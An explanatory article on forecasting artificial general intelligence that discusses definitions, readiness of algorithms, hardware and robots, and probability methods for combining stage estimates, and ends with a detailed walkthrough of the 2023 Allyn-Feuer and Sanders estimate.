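# Algorithms, Computing Hardware and Robots in Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

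## What has to be ready: algorithms, computing hardware and robots

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of work, unlike a system built for one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that would rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Forecasters still differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

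A forecast of AGI is usually a date, or a set of probabilities over dates, and it depends on what the forecaster thinks has to be in place first. That can include algorithms able to do the work, computing hardware to run them on, and robots for the work that needs a body. Some forecasters require only the algorithms and hardware, while others also require robots.

### The three stages

"Algorithms" here covers the design of a neural network, the methods for training it, and the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Current language models first learn to predict huge quantities of text. Developers then give them problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that led to correct answers. The algorithm stage is complete when some combination of design, training and software can do the work in question, regardless of cost.

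*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, adds the requirement that learning be fast. The game-playing program AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours because each game was only a calculation. A car or a robot has to act in the physical world and wait for the result. A learning method that needed decades of such trials would be little use by any near date.

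Developers need many chips to train a model, and every copy needs chips to run. Hardware is ready when enough chips, power and machines exist at an acceptable price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set that price at $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work, including a share of the training cost and a robot body where the task needs one. They think manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) and nearly impossible if it needed a billion.

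Better algorithms need less hardware to reach the same performance. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that they cut the computing power required tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Developers also increase the computing power used for training about fourfold a year. Together, these trends produce a roughly twelvefold annual rise in what forecasters call effective compute. Forecasters therefore can't determine whether there are enough chips without specifying the algorithm that will run on them.

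Robots need a body and control hardware, meaning the sensors, motor drives and on-board computers that run the body in real time. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that the human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move) and some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, and companies have packed thousands of sensors into a single fingertip, but nobody has yet made those tiny sensors durable enough for heavy use. The body also has to keep running for a full working day. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree, can work for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down.

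A ready robot also needs skill, which depends on algorithms. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the goal as a system that can act across many tasks, places and bodies, and learn more when its knowledge falls short, without being redesigned for each task. That is mostly a software problem. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus served drinks at a company event, apparently with people controlling it remotely. Its hardware was good enough to tend a bar, but it lacked the software to do so alone.

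Forecasters who count that missing skill under robots can call algorithms nearly finished, while those who count it under algorithms cannot consider even that stage complete when a program can prove theorems but not pick up a cup. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a separate step for cheap, good robots, but they also cite the difficulty of walking and driving as evidence about algorithms. It helps to check this early when comparing two forecasts stage by stage, because each may count the same weakness under robots, algorithms, or both.

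### What forecasters call AGI

Many AGI targets cover only mental work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated person as their standard and leave out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. The line between mental and physical abilities is not perfectly clear. Burnell and colleagues, who sort human cognition into ten faculties, include control of a body or robotic actuators in the faculty of generating output, alongside speech and text.

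Other targets require one demonstration of robot skill in addition to the mental tests. Forecasting platforms need conditions that somebody can check, such as a robot completing a set task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mention platform questions with such robotics thresholds in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. In principle, a single laboratory machine could meet such a threshold, however much it cost to build.

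The most demanding target is AI that does nearly all work, including physical work, at human cost and at scale. The Open Philanthropy contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in use on a large scale, and they list achievements that would still fall short. These include a machine as intelligent as a person that writes best-sellers and well-cited scientific papers but needs outsized computing power, and a robot that can do most manual labour but is too expensive to replace low-paid workers. Their reading is stricter than the contest's wording, which concerns what AI could do rather than how widely it is used.

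Suppose a system does every desk job, including accounting, drafting contracts, writing software and running research programmes, better than nearly any professional. A million copies of it run for a few dollars an hour each, but it has no hands. This system would be AGI by the standard of Shah and colleagues. It would not yet meet the criteria of a platform question that includes a robot task, though it might within weeks if somebody connected it to a good enough robot. It would also fall short of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard, and a billion more copies would not help, because wiring a house or bathing a patient would still take a person. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on AGI testing, acknowledges that a system could score 95% on cognitive tests and still lack motor control.

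Whether a definition of AGI should leave out physical tasks is partly a question of values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of AGI definitions, argues that ranking the mental above the physical is a normative choice, and that physical tasks look no harder to specify than other tasks. The argument for leaving them out is that intelligence differs from the means of acting on it. A paralysed mathematician, for example, is still a mathematician. A forecaster may reasonably choose either definition, but it would be a mistake to average dates forecast under different ones.

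### Demonstration, price, production and use

Forecast dates also differ because people attach them to different events. One is the first demonstration, when a single system does the work, probably inside the company that built it. Another is affordable operation, when the machine costs no more than a person for the same work. A third is mass production, when factories make as many chips or robots as the work requires. A fourth is wide use, when firms and households have handed the work over to machines.

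Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and its measurable effects on society. They observe that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

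The events have come many years apart for self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's project, said he was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driving licence. Impressive demonstrations followed quickly. A decade later, according to Understanding AI, the project's successor, Waymo, runs driverless taxis in 11 cities, and nobody can yet buy a fully self-driving car. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tabulate 31 predictions about self-driving and grade most of them as too optimistic, but concede that some would count as true if test drives and pilot taxi services were enough.

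The cost of operating a robot depends on much more than its purchase price. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts three years and works 20 hours a day. Its purchase price, spread over 21,900 hours, comes to about 91 cents an hour. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, reports that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people. At a fifth of human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost about $4.60. The purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying a robot, so the full cost would exceed $9. That is still cheap by the $25 standard, but the estimate holds only if the robot can do the job and lasts all three years.

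Robot production can also grow faster than robots' abilities. Makers shipped an estimated 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Most humanoids today are used for research or display, or in early factory and warehouse deployments, and no one has shown that they can do general work.

How long the gaps will last is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Software can spread that fast because a new copy needs only chips to run on, but every robot has to be manufactured.

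Some researchers avoid the problem by defining AGI by ability alone. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues, who proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023, think deployment should not be a criterion, since legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a capable system from being deployed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead count regulation and war among the things that could stop AGI from arriving in time.

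### Reading probabilities over dates

Many forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates instead of naming one year. Such a forecast is best read as a running total, which gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by 2030, by 2040 and so on. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and it need not be the most likely year. The quartiles are the dates at which the total reaches 25% and 75%. Half of the probability lies between them, so a wide gap means the forecaster is unsure.

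80,000 Hours, for instance, very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario in which AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% to a slower one before 2036, and 30% to everything else, leaving aside a major pause in development. If "fast" means by the end of 2029 and the middle 30% is spread evenly over 2030 to 2035, the total grows by five points a year from 2030 and reaches 50% at the end of 2031. The lower quartile falls before 2030 and the upper quartile at an unspecified date after 2035. 80,000 Hours warns that these shares can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the fast scenario to "everything else" would reduce the total by the end of 2035 to 45% and push the median past that date.

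A forecaster may assign some probability to AGI never arriving. If that share is 30%, the remaining 70% is spread over future dates, and the median is still the date by which the total reaches 50%. Dropping the "never" share and rescaling the rest gives the median on the assumption that AGI eventually arrives. This date is earlier, because the original total needs to reach only 35%. If "never" takes more than half, the full forecast has no median date. A low probability by a particular year does not imply a high probability of "never". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put their target at under 1% by 2043 but think it rather likely by 2100.

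Quartiles in a survey may reflect disagreement between people rather than one person's uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a 30% chance. AI had solved one of the problems by October 2026.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

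AI is now very strong at mathematics, software and a good deal of research. According to 80,000 Hours, in October 2026 it solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. On software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks set by the evaluation group METR, the leading models succeed half the time at work that takes a human expert more than 16 hours. For an 80% success rate, the length drops to two or three hours. The models remain weaker at long, messy work with no clear measure of success. Most desk jobs involve plenty of such work, so the imagined system with no hands does not exist yet either.

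General physical work is much further behind. Rivière and Denain found delivery robots and underwater inspection vehicles in commercial service in February 2026, but most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory, with warehouse picking the clearest exception. A humanoid robot has since run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person, yet Karol Hausman of the robotics company Physical Intelligence told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult. Handling objects is harder than running on a steady floor because objects shift and change shape in the hand. Robots also struggle to apply a skill to unfamiliar objects, though this is improving. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration.

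## How separate estimates become one date

A forecaster with separate estimates for software and robots has to combine them. The right calculation depends on whether AGI requires both, whether one has to wait for the other, and whether the same causes would delay both.

In this invented example, AGI means AI that does nearly all work, mental and physical, at roughly human cost. The software for it arrives in either 2030 or 2035, and good, affordable robots arrive in either 2032 or 2040. Each date has a 50% chance. The two arrival dates are independent, so learning that the software came early would not change the odds for robots. Chips are plentiful throughout, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

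### Multiplying probabilities for a deadline

For a fixed deadline T, the chance that both stages finish in time is:

P(both by T) = P(software by T) × P(robots by T, given software by T)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. By 2032 each stage has a 50% chance, so the product is 25%. By 2035 software is certain and robots still have a 50% chance, so the product is 50%.

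The formula is always true, but it is easy to put the wrong probabilities into it. If the software is ready by 2032, investment has probably been heavy and research fast, which makes robots more likely too. A forecaster can use the plain probability for robots only if the two events are independent. In a longer chain, the forecaster has to estimate each new factor assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* has ten factors, which leaves it open to the "multiple-stage fallacy" of splitting an event into many steps and giving each too low a probability.

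The same rule can link years instead of stages. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method, starts from 64 years of AI research without success. It gives a 65/66 chance of failure in the next year and, if that year fails too, a 66/67 chance in the year after. Multiplying sixteen such factors gives a chance of about 0.8 that every year fails, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the method also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research.

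### Taking the latest date when stages run side by side

If work on both stages proceeds in parallel and AGI needs both, it arrives when the slower one finishes:

AGI date = the later of (software date, robot date)

The example has four equally likely outcomes.

| Software | Robots | AGI | Last stage to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2032 | 2032 | Robots |
| 2030 | 2040 | 2040 | Robots |
| 2035 | 2032 | 2035 | Software |
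| 2035 | 2040 | 2040 | Robots |

AGI therefore has a 25% chance of arriving in 2032, 25% in 2035 and 50% in 2040, for a mean of 2036.75. Multiplying the two stages' probabilities at each deadline gives the same result. The rule assumes that neither stage speeds up or delays the other, and that putting the software into the robots takes no extra time.

The combined median is later than the median of either stage. Software reaches 50% in 2030 and robots reach it in 2032, but the chance of having both is only 25% in 2032 and doesn't reach 50% until 2035. In general, if two independent stages each have a 50% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that both are ready is 25%, and with three such stages the chance that all are ready is 12.5%. So a forecaster who uses the latest stage median as the median for AGI will usually give too early a date, unless one stage is so far behind that the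 others hardly matter.

Project managers call this problem merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a building whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. The guidance also describes a Coast Guard ship with 57 activities leading into a single delivery milestone. If each activity had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the rest, the milestone would have had a 56% chance of being met on time.

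*Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, an analysis of the planning method PERT, finds that the bias is large when parallel paths have similar average dates and wide uncertainty. Forecasts of AGI stages are uncertain enough, but whether their average dates are close depends on the forecaster. If robots in the example could arrive only in 2040 or 2050, software would always be ready first and its dates would not affect the combined date.

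*M-PERT*, a proposed revision of that planning method, notes that ignoring the merge also overstates the spread. In the example, the standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) is four years for robots alone but 3.4 years for the combined date, because waiting for software can delay the combined date when robots are early without making it any sooner when they are late.

### When the same causes delay both stages

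The assumption that software and robots will advance independently is hard to defend, because the two fields compete for the same chips and investors, and much of a robot's skill is software.

If the two stages are always early together or late together, AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2032 or 2040. The probability of arrival by 2032 rises from 25% to 50%, while the mean moves only from 2036.75 to 2036. A weaker correlation has a smaller effect. If early software raises the chance of early robots to 70%, the probability of arrival by 2032 is 35%. The stages could also be negatively correlated, for example if a software boom drew engineers and money away from robotics. If one stage were always early when the other was late, AGI could not arrive before 2035 and the mean would be 2037.5.

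The odds for each stage are the same in all of these cases, so two forecasters can agree about software and robots and still disagree by a factor of two or more about the odds of AGI by 2032.

Davidson tried treating AGI as several independent achievements and multiplying their probabilities. Assuming independence rules out reasoning such as "the first two problems were easy, so the third probably is too", and Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic. But the model still improves on treating AGI as one achievement if just two of the achievements are roughly independent.

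Requiring more achievements raised the estimate, though multiplying their probabilities might be expected to lower it. The single-achievement version, with a 1-in-300 chance of success in the first year of research, gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Requiring two achievements gave 5.4%, and requiring a hundred gave 6.9%. Davidson had held the chance of success within the first 100 years fixed, so splitting up the task moved probability from the early decades to later ones. The model also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020. Assuming that many were missing could have lowered the estimate.

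### Adding durations when one stage follows another

Perhaps nobody can build good robots until the software exists, because the software has to design them or supply their skill. The durations then add up:

AGI date = software date + years from software to robots

If robots take either three or ten years after software is ready, again with equal and independent chances, the four equally likely dates are 2033, 2038, 2040 and 2045. Their mean is 2039, more than two years later than when the stages ran side by side. Every year of delay in software now delays AGI by a year, whereas before, it might not have delayed AGI at all because robots could take even longer.

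Adding medians can give the wrong date. The median date for software is 2030 and the median wait for robots is three years, which add up to 2033, but the chance of AGI by then is only 25%. The true median is 2038. Correlation also has a different effect here. If slow software always comes with slow robots, AGI can arrive only in 2033 or 2045. The mean stays at 2039, but the standard deviation grows from 4.3 years to six.

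*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast starts from the date when AI would master a set of research tasks and adds the time needed to close each of seven gaps between that point and the goal, including longer tasks, larger codebases and work without ready-made tests. Each milestone was strictly harder than the last, so the gaps had to be closed in order.

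Lifland's medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months, but the ranges were very wide. The gap for longer tasks, for example, had an 80% range of two to 144 months. The model therefore drew a random duration for each gap, added up the seven durations, and repeated this many times. The draws were positively correlated, on the grounds that if one ability proves hard, the others probably will too.

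The gaps were expressed in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the model then shortened them to account for AI increasingly speeding up AI research. Simply adding the gaps would ignore that the time a later step takes depends on what the earlier steps have made possible. An error in the code for this adjustment shifted the model's median by about nine months.

### Taking the earliest date when there are alternative routes

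Sometimes any one of several developments would be enough. The date is then the earliest of them, and for two independent routes the chance of success by a deadline is:

P(at least one by T) = 1 − P(first not ready by T) × P(second not ready by T)

In the example with stages running side by side, the robots could be humanoids, while a second group of companies builds specialised machines for each trade. This second group has a 50% chance of succeeding in 2035 and otherwise does not succeed until after 2040. The robot stage needs only one of these designs, so it has a 50% chance of being ready in 2032, 25% in 2035 and 25% in 2040. Taking the later of the robot date and the software date gives a mean of 2035.5 for AGI, 1.25 years earlier than with humanoids alone.

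Having a second design helps only if the two designs can fail for different reasons. If both humanoids and specialised machines need the same durable robot hand, the specialised machines might be ready in 2035 only in cases where humanoids had already arrived in 2032, so the second route would not help. A shared cause of success or delay makes early arrival more likely when AGI needs every stage, but less likely when any one of several routes would be enough.

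### Weighting whole scenarios

A forecaster may not know which of these structures is right. The solution is to work out a full set of probabilities for each scenario and average them, giving each scenario a weight:

P(AGI by T) = weight of A × P(AGI by T in A) + weight of B × P(AGI by T in B)

The scenarios must not overlap, and their weights must add up to 100%. In the example, software and robots advancing side by side has a weight of 60%, and robots following software has a weight of 40%. The chance of AGI by 2035 is 50% in the first scenario and 25% in the second, so the combined chance is 40% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25%).

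The AI researcher Ethan Perez gave a forecast of this kind in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Perez defined AGI roughly as a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason". Acting could mean trading stocks or navigating web pages, so the forecast didn't require robots. Perez gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, and a 75% chance that it would need fundamental breakthroughs.

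Perez got the 25% by multiplying the chances of three stages: 3/4 for human-level language ability, 2/3 for adding vision and 1/2 for adding action. The dates came from adding up how long each stage would take. Perez estimated 1.5 to 4.5 years for language (median 2.5), two to six more for vision (median four) and up to six more for action (median two). Added to August 2020, the medians give early 2029, the low ends early 2024 and the high ends early 2037, which match Perez's stated median and range.

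Adding the ends of the ranges is correct if they are absolute limits. If each stage instead had a one-in-ten chance of reaching its high end, three independent stages would all do so only one time in a thousand, and the combined range would be too wide.

Perez spread the breakthrough scenario evenly over the years to 2100 and left 15% of the whole forecast for later dates. That spreads 60% over about 80 years, or 0.75 percentage points a year. With the 25% from the scaling scenario added, the total reaches 50% in about 2054. This overall median isn't typical of either scenario, since the scaling scenario has its median in 2029 and the breakthrough scenario in about 2070.

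People's opinions can be averaged in the same way as scenarios, but it is less clear which method to use. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares averaging the probabilities given for each year with averaging the years given for each probability. One survey asked AI researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

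Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but nearly ignores differences between very low estimates. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and cutting the lower one tenfold, to 0.1%, reduces the average only to 5.05%. Adamczewski also advises publishing at least two points rather than only a median, such as the dates by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%.

Weights should change as time passes without AGI. Davidson gave equal initial weight to three assumptions about the chance of success in the first year of research: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. By 2020 the weight of the most optimistic assumption had fallen to 7%, because if it were true, AGI would very likely have arrived already. Updating the weights cut the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. Perez's weights date from 2020 and would also need updating today.

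In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) weighted methods instead of scenarios. They forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each of the three methods extends a different trend: the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up engineers, or AI companies' revenue. Each author chose their own weights for the methods.

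Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and became somewhat more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three separate models would be. Each method sets only how capable an automated coder has to be, and much of the rest of each estimate comes from a shared model, so an error in that model would affect all three. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for things it leaves out. All of these figures assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen would also need a scenario for a deliberate slowdown, with its own weight.

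### Measuring which stage matters most

Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to run transparent sensitivity analyses on influential AGI models, which examine how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. Different methods of sensitivity analysis can rank the stages differently.

The simplest method is to replace one input at a time. In the side-by-side example, moving the late software date from 2035 to 2030 brings the mean date of AGI forward by 0.75 years, while moving the late robot date from 2040 to 2035 brings it forward by 2.5 years. Both changes speed up a stage by five years in half of all cases. Earlier software helps only when software would have been late and robots are early, which happens a quarter of the time. The gain is then three years, because AGI still can't arrive before the robots do in 2032. Earlier robots bring AGI forward by the full five years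 whenever robots would have been late, which is half the time. If the robot stage had to follow the software stage, speeding up the late case of either by five years would bring AGI forward by 2.5 years on average.

The answer also depends on which summary is used. The software change moves the *median* from 2035 to 2032, while the robot change leaves it at 2035, so software matters more by this measure. Medians jump in an example with so few dates, but even in smoother forecasts a change can affect the mean and the median very differently.

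In Perez's forecast, raising the chance of the action stage from 1/2 to 3/4 would raise the probability of the scaling scenario from 25% to 37.5%. If the 15% probability assigned to dates after 2100 stayed the same, the overall median would move from about 2054 to the early 2040s. In Davidson's model, the most influential input is the chance of success in the first year of research. Raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 increases the probability of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%, with the other inputs at their standard settings.

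Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change. If robots were certain to arrive in 2032, the same software improvement would move the forecast date by 1.5 years instead of 0.75. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed practice across many fields, including 18 papers in economics and finance. Eight of those papers changed one input at a time and five varied the inputs together, although 16 of the 18 had nonlinear models, in which such combined effects are common.

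Another measure is the chance that a stage finishes last, which is 75% for robots and 25% for software in the side-by-side example. Project planners call this the criticality index. *Approximating the Criticality Indices of the Activities in PERT Networks* defines it for a chain of tasks as the probability that the chain takes at least as long as every other chain. McShane (2026), in *Algorithm for identifying and Prioritizing non critical path delays*, traces the index to simulations from 1963 that drew task durations at random.

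The index gives the effect of a small delay. If robots arrived a month later in every case, AGI would arrive three quarters of a month later on average, while the same delay in software would delay AGI by a quarter of a month. The index is a poor guide to large changes, because a stage that moves far enough forward in time is no longer the last to arrive. It doesn't help when one stage has to follow the other, because any delay in either stage then delays AGI by the same amount.

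A further measure is the share of the total spread that a stage causes. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the standard formula for independent inputs:

share due to a stage = variance of the average AGI date, given that stage's date ÷ variance of the AGI date

The variance of the side-by-side AGI date, which is its standard deviation squared, is 11.7. The average AGI date is 2033.5 if robots arrive in 2032 and 2040 if they arrive in 2040. The variance of those two averages is 10.6, so the robot date accounts for about 90% of the total. The average is 2036 with early software and 2037.5 with late software, so the software date accounts for about 5%. The remaining 5% comes from the two dates in combination, because the software date affects the AGI date only when robots are early. A forecaster who could learn one of the two dates in advance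 would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by learning the robot date.

A stage can delay AGI even if it adds nothing to the spread in the AGI date. If robots were certain to arrive in 2034, and AGI would come in 2034 or 2035 depending only on software, robots would account for none of the spread. They would still be the last stage to finish half the time, and getting them two years sooner would bring the mean date forward by a year.

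## Multiplying the odds of each step: the 2023 estimate of under 1% by 2043

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Their forecast is the most explicit one to give separate probabilities to algorithms, computing hardware and robots. The judges of the contest they entered had started from estimates of roughly 10% to 45%.

In this forecast, AGI means AI that already does nearly all kinds of work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour. About nine in ten of the world's workers earn less than that, so the price limit is generous. The estimate of how many chips and robots this would take assumes that AI would do a tenth of the world's paid work, about a trillion hours a year.

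### The ten steps

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Factories and power plants scale up enough | 46% | 1.1% |
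| Regulation does not delay it too long | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

The odds of the two software steps multiply to 24%, and the odds of avoiding all five possible delays multiply to 38%. The three physical steps (running cost, robots, and chips and power) lower the total most, because their odds multiply to 4.4%.

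With the same method and a deadline of 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41%, so their median date for this kind of AGI falls after the end of the century. The largest part of the increase comes from running cost, where the probability of success rises from 16% to 75%. The probability for robots rises from 60% to 90%.

### Algorithms and learning speed

The 60% for algorithms rests largely on four tasks that looked much easier than general intelligence but still frustrated researchers in 2023. The best walking robots ran on hand-written control programs, and one trained as a single neural network often tripped on flat ground. The OpenWorm project had worked for a decade on simulating a nematode whose 302 neurons biologists have fully mapped, but could not get the simulation to crawl or eat. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton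 had said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, but in 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. The case for success is that researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, within a decade of starting to train networks on graphics chips, and 20 years remained until 2043.

The estimate includes only a 40% chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people. People need 20 to 30 years to master skilled work, partly because each attempt builds on the result of the last. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef. If an algorithm that learned at human speed appeared shortly before 2043, AI chemists and lawyers trained with it would be ready in about 2073. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw some ways around this, such as practice in simulations, training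 on vast recordings of people at work, and having many machines practise at once and pool what they learn. They doubted that these would work for enough occupations in time.

### How running cost came to 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their cost estimate on the human brain, which they think performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Other researchers had put the figure as low as 10¹⁵. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

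That reduction can come from cheaper computing or from AGI that needs less computing than a brain:

cost per hour = operations per second needed ÷ operations per second that $1 an hour buys

In 2023, $1 an hour bought about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's chips had improved about 2.1-fold per dollar in three years. Another 15 years at that pace would bring a 38-fold gain, leaving five years to manufacture the improved chips by 2043. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gave a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold, 6% to a thousandfold, 2% to ten thousandfold or more, and 2% to no improvement.

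They were far less sure how much computing AGI would need. They divided the possibilities into ten bands, each about ten times higher than the one before, and gave every band a 10% chance. The lowest was a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less, and the highest was many thousands of brains. The 16% comes from adding up the combinations that cost less than $25:

| Computing needed, as a share of a brain | Hardware gain required | Chance of that gain | Contribution |
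|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 or less | 10× or more | 98% | 9.8% |
| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | 100× or more | 48% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 1,000× or more | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | 10,000× or more | 2% | 0.2% |
| More than 1/10 | Beyond the range | – | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the lowest band, so the result depends mainly on how likely AGI is to need very little computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99% sure that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computing than a brain. The alternative was to make hardware vastly more efficient, but energy use was an obstacle. At 10²¹ operations a second, 2023 chips would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, and physics limits how little energy a transistor can use.

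The final estimate is sensitive to the $25 cutoff. Several combinations cost almost exactly $25, such as 10¹⁷ operations a second on hardware ten times better, and are not counted in the 16%. Counting them raises the probability of this step to about 25% and the final estimate from 0.4% to just over 0.6%.

### What the robots would have to cost

A robot body has to fit within the same $25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed $10 an hour for it and left $15 for computing. Long-haul trucks last about 12,000 hours and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000, so they guessed that a robot would last 20,000:

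20,000 hours × $10 an hour = $200,000 for the body

Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged robot Spot for $75,000. Its humanoid, Atlas, was about three times as big and had about three times as many moving joints, so a price of around $200,000 seemed plausible. Tesla thought its own humanoid could sell for as little as $20,000. The limit therefore fell within the range of informed guesses.

For the quantity, they supposed that 80% of the trillion hours would need a body:

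800 billion hours a year ÷ 20,000 hours per robot = 40 million robots a year

Tesla had taken 13 years to go from building small numbers of its first sports car to building a million cars a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought capable robot bodies were likely by 2043 and worried more about price and scale. They also expected simpler machines, such as robots on wheels, to do many of the jobs. They judged the 60% from these considerations and did not calculate it as they did the 16%.

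Both calculations assume a robot works as fast as a person. At a fifth of human speed, which is within the range Rivière and Denain found, a robot that runs for 20,000 hours would do only as much work as a person does in 4,000. Its body could then cost no more than $40,000, and factories would have to make 200 million robots a year.

### Chips and power depend on the same unknown

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that running AI for a tenth of the world's work would take between 300,000 and 30 million silicon wafers, even if chips became a hundred times better than the H100. Training might take between 20,000 and a billion wafers. They considered seven equally likely levels of need and estimated the chance of meeting each. A "power plant" here means a large one that produces a gigawatt.

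| Wafers needed | Power plants needed | Enough wafers | Enough power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 10 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 5% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 10,000 | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
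| **Average** | | **51%** | **57%** | **46%** |

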